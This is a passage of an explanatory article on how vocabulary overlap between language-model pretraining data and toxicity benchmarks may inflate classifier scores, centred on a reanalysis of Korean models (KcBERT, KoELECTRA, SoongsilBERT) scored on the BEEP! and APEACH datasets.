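# Vocabulary overlap between pretraining data and toxicity benchmarks, and its effect on classifier scores

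## Toxicity classifiers, their benchmarks and the text they learn from

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text, usually a comment or a post, is toxic. Website operators use these classifiers to find comments to remove or send to a moderator, and researchers use them to study online abuse. There is no agreed definition of "toxic". Perspective, a widely used commercial classifier, is designed to detect rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion. *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) uses the same definition. Other projects look for hate speech (attacks on people because of the group they belong to) or for offensive language in general.

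Researchers compare toxicity classifiers by their scores on benchmarks, which are sets of texts that people have labelled as toxic, hateful, offensive or none of these. Most current classifiers are built on a language model already trained on a very large body of text, often from the same kinds of website that supply the benchmarks. If that text resembles a benchmark, the classifier may score higher on it than on toxic language from elsewhere, which would make comparisons less reliable.

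### Building a classifier

Developers first pretrain a model on a corpus, a large body of text with no toxicity labels. They hide words in the text or cut it off at some point, and adjust the model until it predicts the missing words well. The model learns which words tend to occur together, including any slang, insults and abbreviations in the corpus.

Developers commonly turn a pretrained model into a classifier in one of two ways. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on labelled examples so that it outputs "toxic" or "not toxic". In prompting, they leave the model unchanged and ask it a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text should be classified as hateful.

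Fine-tuned models still tend to score higher than prompted ones. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, fine-tuned a model of 4 billion parameters on 36 English hate speech datasets at once. It averaged 70.3 points across 17 test tasks, against 50.4 for the same model with prompting alone. (Most of these points are F1 scores, explained below, and the team did not tune its prompts, so 50.4 probably understates how well prompting can do.) When they repeated the training without the texts from the benchmark being tested, the average fell to 56.4. So roughly 14 of the 20 points gained depended on labelled examples from the same dataset as the test, with the same sources and labelling rules. This result concerns fine-tuning data, not pretraining data, but it shows how much a score can depend on the similarity between training and test data.

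### What a benchmark contains

The Korean benchmark BEEP! is fairly typical. Moon, Cho and Lee (2020), in *BEEP! Korean Corpus of Online News Comments for Toxic Speech Detection*, collected about 10.4 million comments from a popular entertainment news platform. They sampled 1,580 articles, took the 20 comments on each that ranked highest for downvotes, removed duplicates and comments that were very short or very long, and drew 10,000 from the rest. Three annotators labelled each comment "hate", "offensive" or "none", and the majority decided. Agreement was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.496, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

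The team dropped 659 comments that annotators had skipped or could not agree on, then split the rest into three sets. The training set (7,896 comments) is for fine-tuning, the development or validation set (471) is for checking progress and choosing settings, and the test set (974) is for the final score. The team kept the test labels private so that nobody could tune a model to them. Outside researchers therefore often report scores on the development set, whose labels they have.

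Choosing heavily downvoted comments also made the dataset much more toxic than an ordinary comment section. About 58% of it is labeled "hate" or "offensive". Benchmark builders have good reason to select comments this way, since annotators would otherwise spend most of their time on harmless text, but it does affect the scores.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Suppose a classifier goes through 200 comments, half of them toxic, with these results:

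| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Not toxic (100) | 10 | 90 |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic: 80 of 90, or 0.89. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 0.80. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.84 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything.

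Multiplying the bottom row by nine gives 100 toxic comments and 900 harmless ones. The same classifier still catches 80 of the toxic comments and still wrongly flags one harmless comment in ten, which is now 90 comments. Precision drops to 80 of 170, or 0.47, and F1 drops to 0.59.

Real test sets often differ by less than that, but the difference still affects F1. *APEACH* (Yang, Jang and Cho, 2022) compared models on two Korean sets in which 66% and 51% of the texts were toxic. The classifier in the table would get an F1 of 0.86 on the first mix and 0.84 on the second. The gap can be much larger between a test set and real use. *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (2018) reports an F1 of 82% on equal numbers of hateful and safe tweets, but warns that real life probably holds thousands of safe tweets for each hateful one. In one of its three test runs, the system caught 84%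 of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 19% of the safe ones. At those rates, with a thousand safe tweets per hateful one, F1 would be below 1%.

Some researchers report macro-F1, which *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection* (2022) defines as the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. This reduces the effect, but in the example above macro-F1 still falls from 0.85 to 0.76.

ROC AUC avoids this problem. Most classifiers give each text a number, and the developer chooses a threshold above which a text counts as toxic. Each threshold gives a recall and a false positive rate (the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags), which are 0.80 and 0.10 in the table. Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the ROC curve, and AUC is the area under it. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher number than a randomly chosen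 harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Recall depends only on the top row of the table and the false positive rate only on the bottom row, so multiplying all the counts in one row by the same factor does not change AUC.

AUC is a poor guide to how many flagged posts are toxic, even when it is as high as the 0.97 that Gehman and colleagues report for Perspective. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) labelled random samples of tweets from a single day and found that on average only 0.7% were hateful. For the classifiers it tested, average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, had a mean of 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Some of that fall comes from the rarity of hateful tweets, because a classifier that ranks tweets at random gets an average precision equal to the share that are hateful. Some also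 comes from the language of the posts. Many of the tweets that classifiers rated most hateful were merely offensive, and the hateful tweets often attacked different groups from those that academic datasets emphasise.

### Why benchmarks resemble pretraining corpora

People who build toxicity benchmarks need large amounts of public, informal and sometimes hostile writing, which only a limited number of places offer. *Cross-lingual Offensive Language Detection* (2024) reviewed multilingual datasets and found that 47% came from Twitter (now X), 11% from YouTube and 10% from Facebook. Others came from news sites and open forums such as Reddit. Two later reviews, *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) and *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (2025), also found Twitter to be the most common source.

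Developers of language models draw on much the same web text. Gehman and colleagues examined two corpora of about 8 million documents each, both gathered by following links from Reddit. Perspective rated 4.3% of the documents in one, the corpus used to train OpenAI's GPT-2, as more likely toxic than not, and 2.1% of those in the other. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) looked for a narrower category, extremist text and hate speech, in Dolma, an open corpus of about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It gives a lower-bound estimate of about one such document in 2,000. Few came from plainly extremist sites, and more were comments on message boards and general information sites.

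These percentages are small, but they count only the toxic documents. A harmless comment from a football forum contains the same nicknames, abbreviations and jokes as an abusive one from that forum. Resemblance therefore depends on how much of the corpus comes from places like the benchmark's source, which can be nearly all of it. Moon and colleagues released another 2 million unlabelled comments, expecting them to be useful for pretraining Korean models. These come from the same site and the same two years as the comments in the BEEP! benchmark.

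Toxic text in a pretraining corpus is also a concern in tests of whether a model writes toxic text. Gehman and colleagues gave models the first halves of 100,000 sentences and used Perspective to score the continuations. Given a harmless opening and 25 attempts, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation 48% of the time. That figure rose to 77% after further pretraining on toxic documents and fell to 23% after further pretraining on non-toxic ones. Exposure to toxic text makes results worse on this kind of test, but it may improve them on a classification benchmark, where the model only has to recognise toxic text.

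### Three degrees of overlap

A toxicity benchmark might include the invented comment "this singer is a total clown lol, back to karaoke" with the label "offensive". A pretraining corpus can overlap with the comment in three ways.

Vocabulary overlap means the corpus and the benchmark use similar words about equally often. The corpus might contain thousands of remarks like "lol our goalkeeper was a total clown tonight", even though the comment about the singer appears nowhere in it.

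Verbatim overlap means that the corpus contains the comment itself or a long run of its words. This happens if the corpus includes the news page where somebody first posted the comment.

Label leakage means that the pretraining corpus contains a benchmark comment together with its label, for example because it includes a copy of the benchmark's data file, with "offensive" in the column beside the text.

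Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, describe how test data gets into training data. Benchmark builders reuse public material and post their finished datasets on sites that developers scrape, and researchers who test a model through a company's online service give the company the test questions. Benchmark designers generally used to choose both the training set and the test set, so they could keep them apart, but now model developers choose the training data and somebody else chooses the test. Zhang and colleagues checked 30 developers' models and found enough information to judge the overlap for only 9.

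Edman and colleagues consider it highly likely that models have trained on some of the texts in benchmarks built from social media. They say it is harder to assess whether the training data also included the labels.

Vocabulary overlap can vary independently of the other two, so the three are not steps on one scale. A leaked file of 10,000 comments could reveal every answer in a benchmark while hardly changing the word frequencies of a corpus with trillions of tokens. A corpus of news comments can also be very close in vocabulary to a news-comment benchmark without containing any of its texts. A search for copies would then find nothing, and a developer could honestly report zero contamination.

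Vocabulary overlap might still help a model that has not trained on the test comments. Fine-tuning on BEEP! supplies fewer than 8,000 labelled comments, and the test comments will include slang and misspelled insults that are not among them. A model pretrained on a corpus full of news comments may already treat such an insult much like one in the training set, and so classify it correctly. A model pretrained on an encyclopedia will have seen much less of this language.

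There is some evidence outside toxicity that vocabulary overlap affects benchmark scores. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, pretrained models from scratch on four corpora and found that, on each of ten general benchmarks, accuracy was higher for models whose corpus was closer to the benchmark in word frequencies. Those benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice tests, and the models were not fine-tuned for them, so the result makes an effect on toxicity classifiers plausible but is little guide to its size.

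The remaining questions are whether overlap raises scores on toxicity benchmarks and whether it raises some models' scores more than others'. If every model gained three points, the ranking would stay the same, but it would be a mistake to expect the same scores on other toxic text. If only one model gained them, the ranking could be wrong, and somebody choosing a classifier for a different website could pick the worse one. Yang and colleagues suspected this kind of uneven advantage in Korean, where models pretrained on news comments were doing well on a benchmark made of news comments.

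## The Korean comparison that raised the problem

By 2022, BEEP! was the usual way to check how well a new Korean language model handled hate speech. To find out whether it favoured models pretrained on news comments, Yang and colleagues built a second test set, APEACH, from sentences that paid workers wrote for it, and ran seven models on both sets. One model had a clear lead on BEEP! that almost disappeared on APEACH. Yang and colleagues concluded that overlap between BEEP! and the model's pretraining corpus had exaggerated the lead. They may be right, but the results have several other possible explanations.

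### The models and what they learned from

Junbum Lee, one of the three creators of BEEP!, released KcBERT, the model that led the comparison, in 2020. It follows the design of BERT, a widely used type of language model. Most Korean models of this type had been trained on encyclopedias, news articles and books. Lee wanted one that could handle slang, new words and typing errors, so he pretrained KcBERT from scratch on comments under online news articles. The Base version has 108 million parameters and the Large version has 334 million.

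Accounts differ on which news articles the comments came from. Yang and colleagues describe the corpus as 12 GB of comments on political news from Naver, South Korea's largest news platform, as does *Transformer-based Korean Pretrained Language Models* (2021), a survey. But Lee writes in his documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *KcBERT* page, that he collected all comments and replies on heavily commented news articles, written between 1 January 2019 and 15 June 2020. He does not mention politics or any other section of the news. After he removed duplicates and very short texts, about 89 million sentences remained.

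This matters because BEEP! consists of comments that Moon and colleagues took from entertainment news articles published between January 2018 and February 2020, so the two collections share 14 months. They probably share a website too. Moon and colleagues do not name theirs, but the press report they cite about the end of its comment section is about Naver. If KcBERT's corpus includes entertainment news, some BEEP! comments may be in it word for word. If it is all politics, the overlap is mostly in vocabulary. Anybody could check, since Hugging Face's *KcBERT Pre-Training Corpus (Korean News Comments)* page offers the corpus as a public download of 86 million texts. Yang and colleagues report only a TF-IDF measurement of vocabulary similarity, not a search for shared comments.

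KcBERT's main competitor in the comparison is KoELECTRA, which was trained on Wikipedia, NamuWiki (another large Korean online encyclopedia), news articles and the Modu Corpus, a collection from the National Institute of Korean Language. KoBERT was trained on Wikipedia, and DistilKoBERT is a compressed version of KoBERT. SoongsilBERT was trained on the same news comments as KcBERT, plus the Modu Corpus and posts from a college community.

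### Seven models on two test sets

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on the BEEP! training set with the same settings, including 10 passes through the data. They merged the labels "hate" and "offensive" into one toxic class. Then they scored each model on the 471 comments of the BEEP! development set ("BEEP! dev") and on the 3,770 sentences of APEACH.

| Model | News comments in pretraining | F1 on BEEP! dev | F1 on APEACH | Change |
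|---|---|---|---|---|
| KcBERT-Large | yes | 0.8295 | 0.8116 | −0.0179 |
| SoongsilBERT-Base | yes | 0.8261 | 0.8424 | +0.0163 |
| SoongsilBERT-Small | yes | 0.8149 | 0.8228 | +0.0079 |
| KcBERT-Base | yes | 0.8088 | 0.8086 | −0.0002 |
| KoBERT | no | 0.8030 | 0.7885 | −0.0145 |
| KoELECTRA | no | 0.7920 | 0.8101 | +0.0181 |
| DistilKoBERT | no | 0.7570 | 0.7715 | +0.0145 |

KcBERT-Large leads KoELECTRA by 0.0375 on BEEP! dev and by only 0.0015 on APEACH. The gap change is the difference between those two leads:

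gap change = (0.8295 − 0.7920) − (0.8116 − 0.8101) = 0.0375 − 0.0015 = 0.0360.

About half of the change in the gap between KcBERT-Large and KoELECTRA comes from KcBERT-Large's lower score on APEACH, and half from KoELECTRA's higher one. The gap change is more useful than either model's own change because it cancels out anything that makes APEACH easier or harder for both models by the same amount. It still includes the effects of anything that influences the two models differently, and vocabulary overlap is only one such factor.

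The ranking also changes. KcBERT-Large drops from first to third, behind both versions of SoongsilBERT, and KoELECTRA rises from sixth to fourth.

Yang and colleagues also ran a reverse test, in which they fine-tuned KcBERT-Large and KoELECTRA on APEACH and scored them on BEEP! dev. KcBERT-Large got 0.7893 and KoELECTRA 0.7502. Both scores are about 0.04 lower than after fine-tuning on BEEP!, but the lead, at 0.0391, is about the same. (The results of this test list KoELECTRA's earlier score as 0.7916 rather than 0.7920, without explanation.)

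I find no better evidence in the paper for an effect of pretraining.

KcBERT-Large leads on BEEP! dev whichever dataset the models were fine-tuned on, so its lead cannot come only from learning more from BEEP!'s training comments. A lucky fine-tuning run is also a less likely explanation, since separate runs on different data gave almost the same lead. But both tests used the same 471 comments, and KcBERT-Large was the much bigger model in both.

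### Do the other models fit the explanation?

Yang and colleagues reason that KcBERT has an advantage on BEEP! because political and entertainment comments share a style and many words. It has no such advantage on APEACH, because the workers wrote those sentences from scratch on set topics. They also cite SoongsilBERT as evidence. Its Base version scores 0.0034 below KcBERT-Large on BEEP! dev, less than two comments' worth, but 0.0308 above it on APEACH.

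The drops in score on APEACH do not consistently match what the models were pretrained on. If vocabulary overlap alone explained them, models pretrained on news comments should drop more than the others. But KoBERT, which was pretrained on Wikipedia, loses 1.81% of its score, almost as much as KcBERT-Large (2.16%), which was pretrained on news comments. KcBERT-Base was pretrained on the same comments as KcBERT-Large, and its score does not drop at all.

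SoongsilBERT's scores also fit the explanation poorly. Its training data includes KcBERT's comments, so it should also resemble BEEP!, yet both versions of the model score higher on APEACH. The college posts and the Modu Corpus in its training data may have raised those scores. But SoongsilBERT-Base also beats KcBERT-Base on both test sets, by 0.0173 and 0.0338, so it may just be a better model. According to the 2021 survey, it uses a newer training recipe (RoBERTa) and a different tokenizer. The same online account publishes SoongsilBERT and the APEACH dataset.

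On average, the four models pretrained on news comments lead the other three by 0.0358 on BEEP! dev and by 0.0313 on APEACH, which contains no news comments. They keep almost nine-tenths of their lead on APEACH, and the gap narrows by only 0.0045, an eighth of the change in the gap between KcBERT-Large and KoELECTRA.

Some pairs of models in the table learned the same or nearly the same amount from news comments. Overlap should cause almost no difference between their gaps, so these pairs give a rough idea of how much the gaps vary for other reasons.

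| Pair | Lead on BEEP! dev | Lead on APEACH | Gap change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KcBERT-Large over KoELECTRA | 0.0375 | 0.0015 | 0.0360 |
| KcBERT-Base over KoELECTRA | 0.0168 | −0.0015 | 0.0183 |
| KoBERT over DistilKoBERT | 0.0460 | 0.0170 | 0.0290 |
| KcBERT-Large over KcBERT-Base | 0.0207 | 0.0030 | 0.0177 |
| SoongsilBERT-Base over SoongsilBERT-Small | 0.0112 | 0.0196 | −0.0084 |

The gap change for KoBERT and its compressed version is 0.0290, four-fifths of the figure that overlap is supposed to explain. Yet neither model is known to have been trained on news comments.

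### Size, chance and class balance

KcBERT-Large has about three times as many parameters as KcBERT-Base. Yang and colleagues do not give KoELECTRA's size, but the standard Base version is a 423 MB file, close to KcBERT-Base's 417 MB. KcBERT-Base is therefore the fairer comparison, and with it the gap changes by 0.0183, about half as much as with KcBERT-Large. A bigger model might retain more of its corpus and so gain more from overlap. That would explain why KcBERT-Large beats KcBERT-Base mainly on BEEP!, but seven scores per test set are too few to distinguish this from chance.

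Chance could matter a good deal, because BEEP! dev has only 471 comments. If the scores were accuracies, a lead of 0.0375 would be about 18 comments. How surprising that is depends on how often the two models disagree, which Yang and colleagues do not report. If exactly one model is right on 70 comments, and KcBERT-Large wins those 44 to 26, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If they disagree on 100 comments and the split is 59 to 41, the probability is about 9%. So the lead is probably not pure luck, but its size is very uncertain. KcBERT-Base's lead over KoELECTRA would be only 8 comments if the scores were accuracies.

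This calculation accounts only for chance in which comments ended up in the test set. Fine-tuning also involves randomness, such as the order of the training examples, so the same model can score differently on a second run. Researchers often repeat fine-tuning several times and report the average and spread of the scores. Yang and colleagues give one score per model and do not mention repeat runs. They also do not say whether they scored each model after the tenth pass or picked the best version along the way.

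Another problem is that 66% of the texts in BEEP! dev are toxic, compared with 51% in APEACH. If F1 is computed for the toxic class alone, a program that labels everything toxic would score 0.795 on BEEP! dev and 0.675 on APEACH. Yang and colleagues do not say which kind of F1 they use. KoELECTRA and DistilKoBERT score below 0.795 on BEEP! dev, which suggests that the paper uses macro-F1, where the same program would score only 0.398. This is not proof, because a useful but cautious classifier with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.70 would also score below 0.795 on the toxic class.

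Macro-F1 does not solve the problem. Take two invented classifiers that behave in exactly the same way on both test sets:

| | Toxic texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Macro-F1, BEEP! dev mix | Macro-F1, APEACH mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager classifier | 90% | 20% | 0.8505 | 0.8503 |
| Cautious classifier | 80% | 10% | 0.8253 | 0.8489 |

The eager classifier leads by 0.0252 on the first mix and by 0.0015 on the second (before rounding). The gap shrinks by 0.0237, about two-thirds of the change in the gap between KcBERT-Large and KoELECTRA, although neither classifier has improved or worsened. With F1 for the toxic class alone, the change would be 0.0180. Nobody can tell whether the same thing happened in the real comparison without each model's recall and false positive rate, which Yang and colleagues do not publish. If KcBERT-Large flags comments more readily than KoELECTRA does,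 class balance could account for much of the result.

APEACH also differs from BEEP! in its topics and labels. Its workers wrote about ten set topics, including disability, eating habits and education, whereas BEEP! is about celebrities. SoongsilBERT-Base's F1 on APEACH ranges from 0.76 for sexual harassment to 0.90 for education, a far wider spread than between models. BEEP!'s toxic class includes sarcasm and rudeness towards individuals, while many of the hateful sentences in APEACH express a stereotype politely. SoongsilBERT-Base detected two examples written like web comments but missed two formal ones, about women's duty to do housework and men's duty to put up with discomfort. A model's score on APEACH therefore depends partly on how well what it learned from BEEP!'s labels applies to different topics and a different kind of hostility.

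Overlap remains a plausible explanation for part of the gap change. KcBERT-Large led in both tests on BEEP! dev but had almost no lead on APEACH, which is the pattern overlap would produce. But the comparison also varies model size, model design, class balance, topics and labelling rules, so it cannot show whether overlap accounts for any of the 0.0360, or how much.

### Later tests

Scores on other Korean tasks partly support Yang and colleagues. On Hugging Face's *KcELECTRA* page, Lee lists results for KoELECTRA and KcBERT-Large on seven tasks unrelated to toxicity. KoELECTRA scores much higher on most of the tasks that use formal text. For example, it scores 84.5% at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, compared with 70.2% for KcBERT-Large. On informal film reviews, the two score almost the same, at 90.6% and 90.7%. KcBERT-Large is not the stronger model overall, so its higher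 score on BEEP! probably has something to do with the kind of text.

KcELECTRA, Lee's successor to KcBERT, allows a closer comparison because it has the same basic design as KoELECTRA but was pretrained on news comments. It scores 91.7% on the film reviews, about one point more than KoELECTRA, and 74.8% on the sentence-meaning task, almost ten points less. The two models also differ in vocabulary and amount of pretraining text. Still, film reviews differ from news comments, so the extra point looks more like a general advantage on informal Korean than one specific to a single website.

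The gap between the same two models can vary widely between studies. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Korean hate-speech detection using KcBERT*, combined BEEP! with part of another Korean dataset, UnSmile, and fine-tuned several models on 70% of the result. KcBERT got an F1 of 0.806 and KoBERT 0.576, a lead of 0.23. Yang and colleagues found a lead of only 0.006 for KcBERT-Base over KoBERT on BEEP! dev. Jeong and colleagues attribute KcBERT's lead to its pretraining on comments. But KoBERT also did worse than a BiLSTM (0.697), an older kind of network with no pretrained language model, so KoBERT's fine-tuning may have gone wrong. Either way, the choice of data and settings can change the gap between two models by much more than 0.036.

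Lee, Lim and colleagues (2022) built a much larger benchmark, *K-MHaS*, of 109,692 news comments. They drew the comments from KcBERT's published pretraining corpus and from the online repository that holds BEEP!, so KcBERT has already trained on some of the text, though not on the labels. They did not test KcBERT. Among the models they tested, KoELECTRA came first or second on five of six measures, which they attribute to the slang in its pretraining text. But KoBERT, which they describe as pretrained on Wikipedia alone, had the best macro-F1 (0.765 against KoELECTRA's 0.725), which weakens their explanation.

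Yu, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *From Ground Trust to Truth*, supplied the missing KcBERT scores. They fine-tuned KcBERT-Base and XLM-RoBERTa-Base, a multilingual model, on five Korean datasets, which they first rearranged so that half the texts in every test set were offensive. They also tried several learning rates for each model. KcBERT won on all five:

| Dataset | KcBERT's lead (F1 points) |
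|---|---|
| K-HATERS | 2.0 |
| KODOLI | 2.2 |
| K-MHaS | 2.5 |
| KOLD | 3.6 |
| UnSmile | 5.4 |

KcBERT's lead on K-MHaS is the third largest of the five, but it should stand out if training on the same comments greatly raised the model's score. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, since the datasets differ in difficulty and Lee and colleagues do not say how many comments came from each source. The results do suggest that KcBERT usually beats a general model by a few points, and not only on text from its own corpus.

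Fine-tuning data mattered far more in another part of the same study. Yu and colleagues ran the best model for each of the five datasets, which was KcBERT every time, on 9.28 million Naver comments on political news from 2024. The comments were unlabelled, so the team scored the models against a majority vote among three automatic methods. F1 ranged from 42 for the model fine-tuned on KODOLI to 81 for KOLD. Two of the three methods relied on prompted language models, so a low score may partly reflect disagreement with those models rather than error. But all five classifiers had the same pretraining, so pretraining cannot explain the spread.

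Yu and colleagues also tested three Korean large language models with prompting alone. All three scored below the fine-tuned KcBERT on KOLD and K-MHaS. The models had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of how the best current models would score.

BEEP! is still in use. *CulturePark* (2024) used 1,000 of its comments, and 1,000 from K-MHaS, to test large language models adapted to different cultures. *KOMBO* (2026) fine-tunes new Korean models on BEEP! with the same two merged classes as Yang and colleagues. BEEP!'s training and development comments have been online with their labels since 2020, so label leakage may also have raised recent models' scores.

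## How familiar vocabulary helps a toxicity classifier

"Numpty" is a mild British insult for a foolish person. When a classifier processes the comment "our ref is a numpty", a tokenizer first splits it into pieces that are in the model's vocabulary. The model then uses whatever it learned about those pieces in pretraining to build a representation of the comment, a long list of numbers that may or may not distinguish an insult from friendly teasing. Finally, a small classification layer, which developers train on labelled examples, uses those numbers to label the comment toxic or non-toxic.

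A model whose pretraining data often included "numpty" could have an advantage at every step from tokenizer to benchmark score. Researchers have run experiments relevant to each step, but with different models, corpora and benchmarks. Nobody has followed the same words through all the steps, so it is still an inference that these advantages together raise scores on familiar vocabulary.

### Splitting the word

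Developers fix a tokenizer's vocabulary before pretraining, usually by choosing strings that are common in a large body of text. The standard English version of BERT has about 30,000 entries, drawn from general text. When a word is not among them, the tokenizer takes the longest entry that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of what is left, and so on. It might split "numpty" into "num", "pt" and "y". A tokenizer built from football forums might keep the word whole.

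When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, it keeps every letter, so a model can still learn what the sequence means. But each piece also occurs in unrelated words, and a misspelling such as "numptee" produces different pieces from the correct spelling. A word with its own token has its own set of numbers, which training can adjust every time the word appears.

In *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation*, Desai, Kewalramani and Mandal (2025) tested whether giving offensive words their own tokens helps a classifier. They added a few dozen slurs, slang terms and variant spellings to BERT's vocabulary, then fine-tuned the model on the Davidson dataset, which has 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They merged the first two labels into one class and held back a fifth of the tweets, about 4,957, for testing.

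The team was also trying to train on less data, so it ranked the training tweets by how distinctive their words were and kept only the top part. Four of these reduced training sets have results both with and without the added terms:

| Training tweets kept | Accuracy without added terms | Accuracy with added terms | Difference (points) | Difference in test tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96.13% | 96.45% | 0.32 | about 16 |
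| 70% | 96.31% | 96.37% | 0.06 | about 3 |
| 60% | 95.80% | 96.35% | 0.55 | about 27 |
| 50% | 95.50% | 95.86% | 0.36 | about 18 |

Scores are higher with the added terms in every comparison, but never by much. Desai and colleagues give one score per setup and don't report how much scores vary between repeat runs, so chance could account for some of the differences. The two columns also may not be fully comparable, because the paper states the training settings (three passes through the data, in batches of eight) only for the runs without added terms. Both sets of results include the same full-data baseline, with a training time identical to the hundredth of a second, which suggests but does not prove that all the runs used the same settings.

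That baseline used BERT's ordinary vocabulary and scored 96.27%. No run used the added terms with all the training tweets, so the experiment doesn't show whether the terms help when labelled data is plentiful. The team also took some of the terms from the dataset itself and does not say whether it excluded the test tweets. If it included them, the list may suit this test set unusually well.

BERT was not pretrained on the new tokens as single units, so it had to learn their meanings from the labelled tweets. The experiment therefore separates the effect of splitting from the benefit of pretraining on the words in context. On this benchmark the effect was about half a point at most, and BERT already classified 96% of tweets correctly with the insults split into pieces, compared with 83% for calling every tweet toxic. If familiar vocabulary gives a classifier a large advantage, most of it probably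 comes from later steps.

### Reading the word in context

A model learns what a word means from the words around it, so the word's frequency in the training data matters. BERTweet, a model for English tweets, was pretrained on 850 million tweets containing 16 billion words, according to Hugging Face's *BERTweet* page. A slang term that makes up one word in a million on Twitter would occur about 16,000 times in that corpus. At the same rate, it would occur about 45 times in a corpus of 1.5 million comments averaging 30 words each. An encyclopedia might contain it only in an article about slang.

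Too much pretraining on formal text might even lower a classifier's scores. In *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier on top of each of 84 successive snapshots from RoBERTa's pretraining, leaving the snapshots themselves unchanged. On seven hate speech datasets, scores usually peaked at about the second snapshot and then fell quickly. The researchers suggest that a model that has not yet fully learned the syntax of well-written English handles noisy posts better. This is a guess, and ordinary fine-tuning, which also updates the model itself, might remove the difference.

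Experiments that change the corpus and keep the model's design fixed are more informative. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained models of 1.5 billion parameters, small by current standards, on different versions of the same corpora. One was C4, a large collection of English web pages. They used Perspective to give each document a toxicity score from 0 to 1, then removed documents that scored above a threshold. In one run, they removed the least toxic documents instead.

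They then fine-tuned each model on three toxicity datasets. Social Bias Frames consists mainly of social media posts. A language model generated the statements in ToxiGen, which are about minority groups and often only subtly toxic. For DynaHate, people wrote texts designed to fool a classifier, in several rounds. The scores are AUC, multiplied by 100:

| Version of C4 | Share of text kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Average relative change |
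|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic text removed | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4% |
| Unfiltered | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | – |
| Scores above 0.9 removed | 94.9% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9% |
| Scores above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8% |
| Scores above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2% |

The more toxic text the team removed from the pretraining data, the worse the models became at recognising toxicity. The same happened with the Pile, a corpus of 22 sources including web pages, books and code, although the strictest filter there reduced performance by only 2.7%. Every model used the same tokenizer vocabulary, so the loss must have come from the pretraining text rather than tokenization. Fine-tuning did not make up for the loss, even after 10,000 steps of 128 examples each.

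The type of text removed from C4 clearly affected toxicity identification more than the amount did. The strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of C4, and the models became worse at identifying toxicity. When Longpre and colleagues instead filtered out low-quality text, their strictest filter removed 54% of C4, but toxicity identification improved by 1.8%.

Small differences in these results are less reliable. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, one alongside the toxicity filter results and one alongside the quality filter results. On Social Bias Frames the two scores differ by 1.9 points (91.2 and 93.1), and the paper doesn't explain why. That difference is as large as the loss from the strictest toxicity filter on that dataset, and at least as large as the gain from removing the least toxic text. The drop of 8.6 points on the last round of DynaHate is much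 harder to attribute to chance.

That drop is hard to attribute to lost slang, though. Social Bias Frames should contain more everyday internet vocabulary than DynaHate, yet its score fell far less. Its own labelled examples may have supplied the missing words, or the filter may have removed something more general than vocabulary, such as examples of how people express hostility. A threshold of 0.3 is also low enough to remove a good deal of text that is merely rude or informal.

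Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile. Removing the web crawl lowered toxicity identification by 1.9%. Removing books lowered it by 1.3%, and removing pages linked from popular Reddit posts lowered it by 1.5%, although each made up only about 7% of the corpus. Removing the "Social" category changed almost nothing (+0.1%), but that category was only 1.2% of the corpus and included chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, European Parliament proceedings, company emails and subtitles. Removing it was therefore a poor test of the kind of social media that supplies toxicity benchmarks.

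Developers also filter in different ways, so two "filtered" corpora may lack quite different insults. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of web pages, looking only at passages that mention identifiable people. One word list mostly caught sexual terms and another mostly terms related to race. Two automatic toxicity classifiers flagged 2,155 and 2,649 sentences, but only 36% of the 2,649 were among the 2,155. Quality filters kept most toxic sentences. One that discarded 45% of all sentences still kept 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

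Stranisci and Hardmeier did not train any models, so their results don't directly measure the effect on detection scores. But the results suggest it is risky to apply Longpre and colleagues' percentages to a model with a different filter. Often nobody outside the company that trained a model can tell what filter it used. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent developers tend not to release their filtering code and describe their methods only vaguely, if at all.

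### Telling insult from banter

"Numpty" means a fool, but whether a comment containing it is toxic depends on how the word is used. Friends call each other numpties, and a comment may quote the word or object to it. A useful representation has to encode these uses differently from insults so that the classification layer can separate them.

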